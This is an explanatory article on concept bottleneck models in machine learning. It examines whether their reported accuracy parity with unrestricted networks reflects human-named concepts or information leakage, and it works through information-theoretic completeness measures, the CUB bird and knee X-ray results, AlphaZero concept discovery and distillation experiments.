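# Concept bottleneck models: do human concepts cost accuracy, or hide where it comes from?

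## What a concept bottleneck is and what a claim of parity says

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first describes the input using concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". It then predicts the answer from that description. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to a label through layers of unnamed numbers, so a doctor can learn little from them about why it graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis. With a concept bottleneck model, the doctor can read the list of concepts, change an entry, and see whether the answer changes.

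Early versions of the concept bottleneck, from around 2009 and before it had that name, recognised faces and animals less accurately than networks trained end to end, that is, from raw input to answer with nothing prescribed in between. This left the impression that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the design on modern image networks and reported accuracy comparable to that of unrestricted ones. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) likewise describe early models that had full concept labels and matched or outperformed black-box networks. Parity here means accuracy equal or nearly equal to that of an unrestricted baseline, which is a network with the same backbone (the large part that processes the image) and the same data, but no bottleneck.

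### Birds, attributes and species

A common test case is CUB, a collection of bird photographs that Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011) and assembled with help from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Caltech lists 11,788 images, 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. The raw attributes are noisy because a single worker with no special knowledge of birds supplied each one, and where one worker saw a red belly, another might choose "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore gave all images of a species the majority label for each attribute. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species share, which left 112.

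Because of the vote, every training photograph of a species carries the same 112 labels, even if a branch hides the belly or the bird is a female that looks unlike the males. The labels have become a code for the species, so an encoder can in principle predict the correct labels for a hidden belly by recognising the species.

The model has two parts. A concept encoder, g, takes the photograph x and produces 112 scores. A label predictor, f, predicts the species from those scores, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). For the birds, g is Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on a large general photo collection, and f is a single linear layer. That layer has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, each of which sets how strongly one attribute counts for or against one species. Converting an existing network takes little work. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to one unit per concept and add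 a training loss that pulls each unit toward its concept.

### Three training regimes and the weight λ

Training requires images labelled with both the concepts c and the answer y. At test time the model gets only the image. L_C is the loss on the concepts, summed over all of them, and it grows as the predicted concepts depart from the labelled ones. L_Y is the corresponding loss on the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the model.

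*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, each to the true labels:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

The label predictor learns from flawless descriptions and then, at test time, has to work with the encoder's flawed ones.

*Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and fits the label predictor to what the encoder actually produces:

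$$\hat c_i = \hat g(x_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat c_i), y_i)$$

If the encoder often confuses grey wings with brown ones, the label predictor can now learn to give wing colour less weight.

*Joint* training fits both at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \,\big]$$

Here the loss on the species also reaches the encoder, which can shift its concept scores toward whatever helps the answer. The weight λ determines how strongly training penalizes such shifts. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one layer sized to the number of concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues searched over λ and, among the values that preserved high concept accuracy, chose the one with the highest task accuracy. This was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for a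 second task, on knee X-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the choice.

The two λ values are hard to compare. The concept loss is a sum, so a λ of 0.01 with 112 bird attributes is equivalent to a weight of 1.12 on their average loss. The tasks also use different losses, squared error for X-rays and cross-entropy for birds. Without the number of concepts and the type of loss, a reader can't tell much from λ about how heavily training penalized concept errors.

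### Hard scores, probabilities and logits

The encoder can pass on each concept in several forms. A hard score is 0 or 1. A soft score is a real number, usually a probability p or a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so logits spread out the differences between probabilities close to 1. Some later designs represent each concept as a vector. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels more narrowly: "hard" for independently trained models with binary scores, "soft" for jointly trained models with probabilities, and "logit" for jointly trained models with logits.

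A bottleneck of 112 hard scores, each zero or one, passes at most 112 bits per photograph, whereas continuous scores have no such limit in principle. Knab and colleagues found that most published models use continuous scores. In independent training, the label predictor learns from zeros and ones, but at test time it receives whatever the encoder produces unless someone adds a threshold, so independent training alone does not make a model hard.

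Koh and colleagues pass logits to the label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models. When they used probabilities instead in the joint model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes optimisation harder. Or the squashed scores may leave less room for information beyond the concept. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

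### Measuring information in bits

Deciding between such explanations requires a measure of how much a score carries. Entropy, written H(y), is the average uncertainty about a variable before one learns anything else:

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 200 equally common species has log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which a second variable removes:

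$$I(a;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid a)$$

where H(y|a) is the uncertainty about y that remains, on average, once a is known.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate their account of leakage with a task small enough to work out by hand. There are two binary concepts, c1 and c2, and the answer is y = c1 OR c2, so y is 1 unless both concepts are 0. Let the concepts be independent and fair, like two coin tosses. Then y is 0 a quarter of the time, and

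$$H(y) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose someone reveals c1. If it is 1, the answer is 1 and no uncertainty remains. If it is 0, the answer equals c2, a coin toss worth a full bit. Each case occurs half the time, so H(y|c1) = 0.5 and

$$I(c1;y) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

By symmetry, c2 also carries 0.311 bits. Together the two concepts determine the answer, so they carry all 0.811 bits. This is 0.189 bits more than the sum of their separate contributions, because some of the information is available only when both concepts are known.

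In this example, c1 carries 0.311 bits of information about the answer, but knowing it does not improve accuracy. Someone who always guesses 1 is right 75% of the time. Someone who knows c1 is right whenever c1 is 1 and half the time otherwise, which is also 75% overall. Most of the difficulty in interpreting parity arises because accuracy can stay the same even when a concept provides information about the answer.

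### The results behind the claim

Besides the birds, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of the disease. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, through ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists labelled these concepts in each image, and they use the same concepts to assign the grade.

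The table gives their test results. Bird error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species. Knee error is the root mean squared error on a grade from 0 to 3. The ± figures are two standard deviations over training runs with different random seeds.

| Training regime | Birds: bottleneck | Birds: unrestricted baseline | Knees: bottleneck | Knees: unrestricted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
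| Independent | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Sequential | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Joint | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck does not increase error, and two of the three training regimes beat the baseline by more than the variation between runs. On the bird task, independent and sequential models have error rates 6.5 and 6.8 percentage points higher than the baseline. Joint training cuts the gap to 2.4 points, which is still more than the variation between runs can explain. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable on both tasks, but on a strict definition the bird models reach near-parity at best, and only with joint training, which lets the training signal from the final label change the concept predictions.

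They also trained two other models for comparison. The baseline in the table has a layer as narrow as the bottleneck but is trained without the concept loss. The first comparison model removes that layer, which changed the error very little (17.3% on birds, 0.443 on knees), so the narrow layer itself does not hurt accuracy. The second learned to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to base its answer on them. Its error was 16.2% on birds, the lowest of any model, and 0.425 on knees. This multitask model is arguably the fairer baseline, since it learns from the same concept labels as the bottleneck. Compared with it, the joint model's gap on birds grows to 3.7 points, and its advantage on knees shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs. Much of the bottleneck's advantage on knees may therefore come from the extra labels.

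Data preparation also favoured the concepts. In the X-ray study, radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in participants who reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis of the same data, set the missing values to zero for everyone else. The concepts then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades. This was a sensible way to handle the missing labels, but it also removed a distinction that an unrestricted network might have learned. Parity was therefore shown only for the merged task.

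The bird models predict their concepts well, with an average error of 3.4% under independent and sequential training and 3.1% under joint training. That is three to four wrong attributes out of 112 in a typical photograph. Koh and colleagues take low concept error as a sign that the model's concepts match the human ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score can predict its concept almost perfectly and also carry other information.

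### Two readings of parity

One explanation of parity is that the encoder predicts the concept labels well and those labels contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the second condition as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, which means that the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known. A concept set that meets this condition is complete.

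Alternatively, other information may reach the label predictor, either inside the concept scores, which is called leakage, or through a side channel, an extra path from the input to the label predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design allows leakage, because training requires each concept's representation to predict that concept but the loss does not prevent it from encoding more. In the worst case, the paper notes, a single representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss. Side channels are often added deliberately. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of models that include one because the concepts alone limit accuracy.

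In the OR task, the same score can have either explanation. If the input reveals both concepts, an unrestricted network can reach 100%. A bottleneck with c1 and c2 that also reaches 100% may be using only the concepts, as intended. If c2 is removed, a label predictor that receives only the true value of c1 can reach at most 75%, because it lacks half a bit of information about the answer. If the model still scores 100%, that information has come through the score for c1 or around it. Parity reveals the leak here because the ceiling is known. With real images and dozens of concepts, nobody knows the ceiling in advance, and finding it takes a separate test.

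Parisini and colleagues ran that test for CUB. A label predictor trained on the true attributes reached an accuracy of 1.000, as expected, because the attribute labels act as a code for the species. The concepts therefore suffice in principle, and the independent model's errors must come from misread attributes and from a label predictor that was never trained on such misreadings. This does not explain why joint training improves accuracy. The sequential and joint bird models both pass logits, but the species loss reaches the encoder only in the joint model, which raises accuracy by 4.4 points. The encoder may have learned to read the attributes that matter most for telling species apart, which would fit the slightly lower concept error. Or it may have learned to encode hints about the species in the logits. The accuracy table is equally compatible with both explanations, and a single model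 can do some of each.

More recent results are less favorable to concept bottleneck models. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, write that models with concepts chosen in advance often perform significantly worse than black-box networks once one controls for leakage. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the bottleneck often lowers accuracy, and argues that side channels narrow the gap but make models less interpretable. Both papers introduce a method meant to close the gap, and a wide gap makes such a method look more valuable. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models leak but disputes that this is always bad, arguing that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and responsive to correction. Even if it does, users need to know whether a model's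 parity with black-box networks depends on leakage.

### What each check can decide

A completeness test shows how accurately the concepts alone can predict the label, using a flexible predictor trained on the true concepts. If that predictor falls short of the unrestricted baseline, a bottleneck model that matches the baseline must be using other information. If the predictor reaches the baseline, the concepts could be enough, though the trained bottleneck model may still be using something else. Comparing the bottleneck model's accuracy with that of a well-matched baseline, on more than one dataset and under changed conditions, shows whether there is any parity to explain.

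Leakage measures use the concept scores themselves. In the OR task, the true concept c1 carries 0.311 bits about y, so a score for c1 that carries more contains information the concept does not, however accurately it predicts c1. Another test is to replace the concepts with meaningless ones. If random words do as well as expert terms, the accuracy is no evidence that the concepts' meaning contributed anything. Altering the input, for instance by covering the beak, can test whether the "hooked beak" score depends on beaks or on something that tends to accompany them.

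If a model has a side channel, disconnecting it shows how accurate the model can be with the named concepts alone. An intervention replaces predicted concepts with their true values and has the model predict again. Accuracy should improve if the model relies on the concepts as people understand them. Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, but they warn that a rise does not rule out leakage, since some leaky models improve a lot when their concepts are corrected.

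## Checking whether the concepts can carry the task

A complete concept set leaves the input almost nothing to add about the answer. The condition compares two uncertainties:

$$I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx 0$$

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label Y when only the concepts C are known, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty that remains when the input X is also known. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a stricter condition for completeness, counting a concept set as incomplete whenever H(Y|C) is above zero.

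The two definitions agree when the input determines the label, as in the OR task, but differ when labels are noisy. Suppose y is c1 OR c2, except that an annotator flips one label in ten at random. Knowing both concepts still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about y. No network can remove this uncertainty, because the input contains no information about which labels were flipped. The concepts are therefore incomplete under the strict definition but complete under the conditional one. The conditional definition is more useful for judging parity, since the same noise limits the unrestricted baseline.

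Recent work treats incomplete concepts as the normal case. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* assumes them throughout as the realistic setting, and Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) write in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that incompleteness can limit a model's performance in practice.

### The ceiling in the OR task

A strict bottleneck passes on only the true values of its concepts, and this gives it an exact accuracy limit. For each combination of concept values, the best guess is the most common answer, so the highest possible accuracy is

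$$A^* = \sum_c p(c)\,\max_y p(y \mid c)$$

For the OR task without c2, the formula gives an accuracy limit of 75%. In half the cases c1 settles the answer, and in the other half both answers are equally likely, so the limit is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½. A model that scores 100% must get the missing half bit of information from something other than the value of c1.

A smaller excess also requires information beyond c1. A model that scores 90% needs the least if all its errors fall where c1 is 0, which makes its error rate there 20%. The answer is a fair coin flip in those cases, so predicting it with 20% error takes at least 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, where 0.722 is the entropy of a 20/80 split. Since c1 is 0 half the time, the model must have an average of at least 0.139 bits of information about the answer beyond c1.

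### Estimating the ceiling from the true concepts

With real data, nobody can write down p(y|c) for every case, since 112 yes-or-no attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Parisini and colleagues estimate the ceiling by training increasingly flexible label predictors on the true concept labels, without the images. They take the accuracy at which extra flexibility stops helping as the concept set's reference accuracy. Removing some concepts lowered it from 1.000 to 0.836 for the birds and from 0.999 to 0.840 for a skin-lesion task.

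The increasing flexibility is needed because a missing concept and an overly simple label predictor can produce the same accuracy. Suppose each of three symptoms occurs independently in half of patients. If a diagnosis applies to patients with one or two of the symptoms, because all three together point to another disease, the best linear rule diagnoses everyone with at least one symptom. It gets seven of the eight combinations right, or 87.5%. If the diagnosis instead applies to patients with at least one of the three symptoms, but the records omit the third, the best rule diagnoses everyone with a recorded symptom. It misses the one in eight patients who have only the unrecorded symptom, so it is also right 87.5% of the time.

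A small neural network trained on the true symptoms would reach 100% on the first diagnosis but stay at 87.5% on the second, because two symptoms don't determine the third. This difference matters because many published models use a linear label predictor so that people can read its weights. If such a model is trained jointly, it can leak even when the concept set is complete, because its encoder can detect from the input that a patient has all three symptoms and shift the scores until the linear rule gives the right answer.

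The concept encoder can also cause a shortfall. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) trained a hard bottleneck on the birds with all 112 attributes, a set they found to be complete. The model classified the species correctly in 79.5% of photographs. Its encoder predicted each attribute separately, so it could not account for attributes that exclude each other. When they made each attribute prediction depend on the earlier ones, species accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the share of photographs with every attribute correct rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. So if a hard model is less accurate than the baseline, that is weak evidence that concepts are missing.

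On the bird dataset, the reference accuracy is also too high to reveal leakage. Even for the reduced attribute set, it is 83.6%, above the 82.5% accuracy of Koh and colleagues' unrestricted baseline. A bottleneck built on the reduced set could use leaked information to match the baseline and still stay below the reference accuracy. The reference accuracy is this high because the majority-vote labels include attributes that the photograph does not show.

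The test is much more informative when the ceiling lies well below the baseline. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a small example with three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no label:

| Predictor | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input to concept | 87.0% |
| True concept to label | 74.5% |
| Soft concept scores to label | 95.9% |
| Input to label, no bottleneck | 99.3% |

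With three mutually exclusive concepts, a label predictor can assign only one label to each concept, so even a more flexible predictor could not exceed 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts. The bottleneck model scored 95.9%, even though its encoder picked the wrong concept for 13% of inputs. The extra 21.4 points must come from information about the label that is in the encoder's scores but not in the true concepts.

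### Turning the comparison into a score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, express completeness as a ratio. They start from a network that someone has already trained and split it in two. The first part, φ, turns the input into the activity of an intermediate layer, and the second part, h, turns that activity into class probabilities, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). A concept is a direction in the intermediate layer. The completeness score of m concepts is

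$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r}$$

The list v_c(x) holds one number per concept, which measures how strongly the layer's activity points in that concept's direction. Yeh and colleagues discard values below a threshold because they take a low value to mean only that the concept is absent. The decoder g estimates the layer's activity from these numbers. It can be any function, and "sup" stands for the best one available. In the experiments, g is a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. The second part, h, stays fixed, so only g is trained and the score describes this particular network.

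The score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, a_r, from both the numerator and the denominator. A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than chance, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the network's accuracy. Yeh and colleagues also describe a version for a dataset with no network to explain, in which g predicts the label directly.

The score depends on the baseline a_r. In the OR task with only c1, a coin-flip baseline of 0.5 gives a score of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Always guessing 1 is correct 75% of the time, so using that as the baseline gives a score of 0. Yeh and colleagues show that when the answer depends on the parity of all the concepts, a set missing just one concept can score 0 even against a coin flip.

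A high score also doesn't show that the network needs the concepts. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues proved in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) that, for a binary concept and a binary prediction, the main term of the score depends only on sufficiency, meaning how strongly each value of the concept determines the prediction. Knowing that an animal is a Persian cat is enough to call it a feline, but a network can recognise felines without having that concept.

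The harder problem for a claim of parity is that v_c(x) consists of real numbers taken from the network. The decoder can use their exact values, including any information unrelated to the concept. In the OR task, for example, a soft score for c1 could be 0.9 when c1 is 1, 0.3 when only c2 is 1, and 0.1 when both are 0. Rounded to 0 or 1, this score is always right about c1, but a label predictor with a threshold of 0.2 can also predict the OR label from it without error.

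| What the label predictor receives | Bits about y | Best accuracy | Completeness score (a_r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True c1 | 0.311 | 75% | 0.5 |
| True c1 and c2 | 0.811 | 100% | 1 |
| Soft score for c1 that also encodes c2 | 0.811 | 100% | 1 |

The same thing happens with the measured accuracies in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. With a_r at 0.5, the true concepts have a completeness score of (0.745 − 0.5)/(0.993 − 0.5) = 0.50, while the soft scores for the same concepts give 0.93. Someone who saw only the 0.93 would think the concept set was nearly complete. Yeh and colleagues warn that if the completeness score is very high but the concepts make little sense to people, the network's decisions may depend on things that are hard to explain. Testing whether the named concepts suffice requires computing the completeness score from their true values.

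### Counting information instead of correct answers

Havasi and colleagues object that even a perfect accuracy-based score does not establish that I(Y;X|C) is zero. A small example shows why. Suppose a group of patients share the same concept values, half of them are old and half young, and a disease affects 90% of the old and 60% of the young. The scan reveals age, but age is not among the concepts. With or without age, the best guess is "ill" for every patient, which is right 75% of the time. Judged by accuracy, the concepts are therefore complete. Yet knowing a patient's age reduces the uncertainty about the disease from 0.811 to 0.720 bits, so a bottleneck that leaked age would give better probabilities with the same accuracy.

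Havasi and colleagues define completeness as the share of the available information that the concepts hold:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

The denominator minus the numerator is I(y;x|c), so the ratio equals 1 exactly when the concepts are complete. For c1 alone in the OR task, the ratio is 0.311/0.811 = 0.38.

Estimating the ratio for images requires an additional model. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to a hard bottleneck, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables z that the encoder extracts from the input. The label predictor receives the true concepts and z. A small second network then learns to guess z from the concepts alone. The denominator of the ratio is how much probability the label predictor gives to the right answer when z comes from the input. The numerator is the same measurement with the guessed z. If the two are equal, the input contributed nothing beyond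 the concepts.

Havasi and colleagues tested the measure on the birds and on hospital records by training on only some of the concepts. The hospital task is to predict an early-warning score from 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", in five groups, one for each vital sign. On both tasks, the completeness ratio rose to 1 as they added groups of concepts. On the birds, it reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting species from the true attributes had peaked. They explain that some attributes, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help to identify the species but are not visible in the photograph. Adding these attributes raises that accuracy but does not change the ratio. The ratio therefore avoids part of the trouble with the bird labels, because it measures what the photograph adds to the concepts.

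If the side channel misses information in the image, the ratio's denominator is too small and the concepts look more complete than they are. Havasi and colleagues used 100 unnamed variables for the bird dataset because adding more brought no significant improvement. A shortage of variables is therefore unlikely, though the encoder could still have missed something in the image.

### Bounding incompleteness by reconstruction error

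Both scores require someone to train an extra predictor and hope that it is close to the best one. For concepts that an algorithm discovers inside a trained network, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive a guarantee that avoids this search. An encoder turns the activity of a layer into concept representations, and a decoder tries to restore the activity from them. Three errors then stand in a fixed order:

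$$\text{model completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

Reconstruction error measures how far the restored activity is from the original. Fidelity error measures how much the network's output changes when the rest of the network runs on the restored activity. Model completeness error is the error that remains when the best possible predictor maps concepts to the network's outputs. All three are root mean squared errors over the same inputs. The left inequality holds because the best predictor can't do worse than the one the decoder provides. The right one holds if the rest of the network is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the layer's activity changes the output by at most L times as much. With L = 4 and a reconstruction error of 0.05, model completeness error is at most 0.2.

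A large reconstruction error doesn't show that the concepts are incomplete, because the decoder may fail to restore details of the layer that never affect the output. The guarantee also covers agreement with the network's outputs, not with the correct answers, so concepts that perfectly reproduce a mistaken network have an error of zero. The inequality doesn't depend on what the concepts mean either, so an encoder that copies the whole layer allows exact reconstruction and gets a perfect guarantee. For a bottleneck with named concepts, the bound therefore can't replace the test with true concept labels.

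### Tasks for which people lack the concepts

If a completeness score is too low, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, suggest labelling more concepts that might be relevant. This works if the missing concept is something like belly colour, but not if the network relies on something for which people have no concept.

Chess is a good place to look for such cases, because people have studied it for centuries and programs have long played it better than they do. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. The researchers compared the line it rated best with lines it rated lower, and looked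 for a sparse direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger at each step of the best line. Each such direction was a candidate concept and a possible reason for the plan.

They then filtered the candidates in two stages. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second stage, a novelty filter, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

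Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
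| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may just have learned to expect counterintuitive moves. The study had no untaught group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from practice. The novelty filter is also imperfect, since a pattern missing from human games may still be familiar to the people who played them.

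The concepts were hard to name even when the players could apply them. In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what this position had in common with the others that shared the same direction in the network. They therefore taught through examples, and they note that a truly new concept may need a new word.

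The study did not measure how much of AlphaZero's strength established chess terms can explain, so it gives no completeness score for the game. It does suggest that a low score could mean AlphaZero uses properties that even their discoverers can describe only roughly. Annotators can't label thousands of positions for such properties, so a bottleneck built from existing chess terms would have no obvious way to match AlphaZero. If it did match AlphaZero, the most likely explanation would be that its scores for "king safety" or "space" carried information beyond what those terms mean.

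## Measuring what the bottleneck costs in accuracy and generalization

The accuracy lost to a bottleneck is the accuracy of an unrestricted baseline minus that of the bottleneck model. This difference measures the bottleneck's effect only if the two models are otherwise alike.

The backbone matters most. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 54.64% for its best bottleneck, which is built on Perception Encoder, a strong 2025 image network. It also reports 43.68% for an earlier design, Label-free CBM, but that figure comes from the design's own paper, which predates Perception Encoder. A linear classifier on features from ResNet-50, an older network, reaches 47.33%. The better backbone could explain the whole seven-point gap between this classifier and the new bottleneck, so the gap doesn't show that concepts add accuracy.

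If the backbone stays frozen, the natural baseline is a linear classifier trained on the same features. If training also adjusts the backbone, as in the bird and knee models of Koh and colleagues, the baseline's backbone should be trained the same way. Both models should get the same training images and an equally thorough search for good settings, and each should be trained several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

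The concept labels are harder to match, because an ordinary baseline never sees them. A multitask network like the one Koh and colleagues trained does, so it is a useful second baseline for separating the benefit of the extra labels from the effect of forcing the answer through the concepts.

Testing on one dataset is not enough either. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird dataset, which is unusual because its attributes are labeled at the species level.

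### How much distillation recovers

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* makes the comparison with a frozen ResNet-50. A small network with one non-linear layer turns the image features into concept scores, and a linear layer turns those scores into the answer. The language model GPT-3 generates the concepts from the class names, and SAIL, a model trained to match images with text, rates how well each concept fits each image. The small network is trained to reproduce those ratings, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand.

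The researchers then add distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The teacher is the baseline, the linear classifier on the same features. For a photograph labeled only as a wolf, the teacher might give 70% to wolf and 25% to husky, so the bottleneck also learns which mistakes are nearly right. The table shows accuracy on Places365 and on ImageNet100, a set of 100 object classes.

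| Dataset | Plain bottleneck | With distillation | Linear classifier | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

Even with distillation, the bottleneck model scores 5.8 points below the baseline on objects and 11.9 points below it on scenes. The true gap could be larger or smaller. The baseline has neither a non-linear layer nor access to SAIL's ratings, and adding both might raise its score and widen the gap. The plain bottleneck used the settings chosen for the distilled one, so some of the gain from distillation may come from better-suited settings.

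In a further experiment, removing the non-linear layer from the concept encoder raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 87.96%, and adding distillation raised it to 90.37%, less than a point below the baseline. The accuracy loss is small because the bottleneck barely restricts the model. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear layer, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier whatever its concepts are called, and it scores about as well with random strings as concepts.

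The researchers warn that the distilled models still need testing for leakage. They train the concept encoder first and use the teacher only for the final layer, so distillation can't add information to the concept scores. It can still teach the final layer to exploit information the scores already contain. The scores have room for plenty of such information, since the ImageNet100 model has 4,751 of them, more than twice the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 supplies.

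### Stronger backbones and different concept scores

With Perception Encoder as the backbone, the distilled bottleneck reaches 96.14% on ImageNet100, close to the linear classifier's 96.56%. If the test set has the usual 50 images per class, the difference is 21 images out of 5,000. The backbone may not account for all of this result, because the model also takes its concept ratings from SigLIP, another image-text model, instead of SAIL. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports all four combinations of backbone and rating model, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

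| Backbone | Source of concept ratings | Bottleneck | Linear classifier | Gap in points | Extra errors relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SAIL | 85.56% | 91.30% | 5.74 | 66% |
| ResNet | SigLIP | 90.12% | 91.30% | 1.18 | 14% |
| Perception Encoder | SAIL | 93.56% | 96.56% | 3.00 | 87% |
| Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.14% | 96.56% | 0.42 | 12% |

Changing only the source of the ratings cuts the ResNet gap from 5.74 to 1.18 points, while changing only the backbone cuts it to 3.00. The last column shows the percentage by which the bottleneck's errors exceed the baseline's. With SigLIP, the bottleneck makes 14% more errors on the weaker backbone and 12% more on the stronger one, so the gap in points shrinks mainly because both models make fewer errors on the stronger backbone. With SAIL, the percentage is higher on the stronger backbone.

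SigLIP's ratings might describe the concepts better, or they might carry more information from the image. In the same paper, the researchers measured how well a concept list suits a dataset by computing how evenly the ratings spread over the 100 highest-rated concepts for each image. A perfectly even spread gives an entropy of 4.61 (using natural logarithms), and a lower value means that a few concepts stand out. With SAIL, sensible concepts have an entropy of 3.66 and random strings 4.57. With SigLIP, the figures are 4.49 and 4.52. So the ratings that nearly eliminate the loss of accuracy hardly distinguish sensible concepts from random strings by this measure. This does not prove leakage, since the two models also spread their ratings differently in general, but the 96.14% result needs further testing before anyone concludes that using concepts doesn't reduce accuracy.

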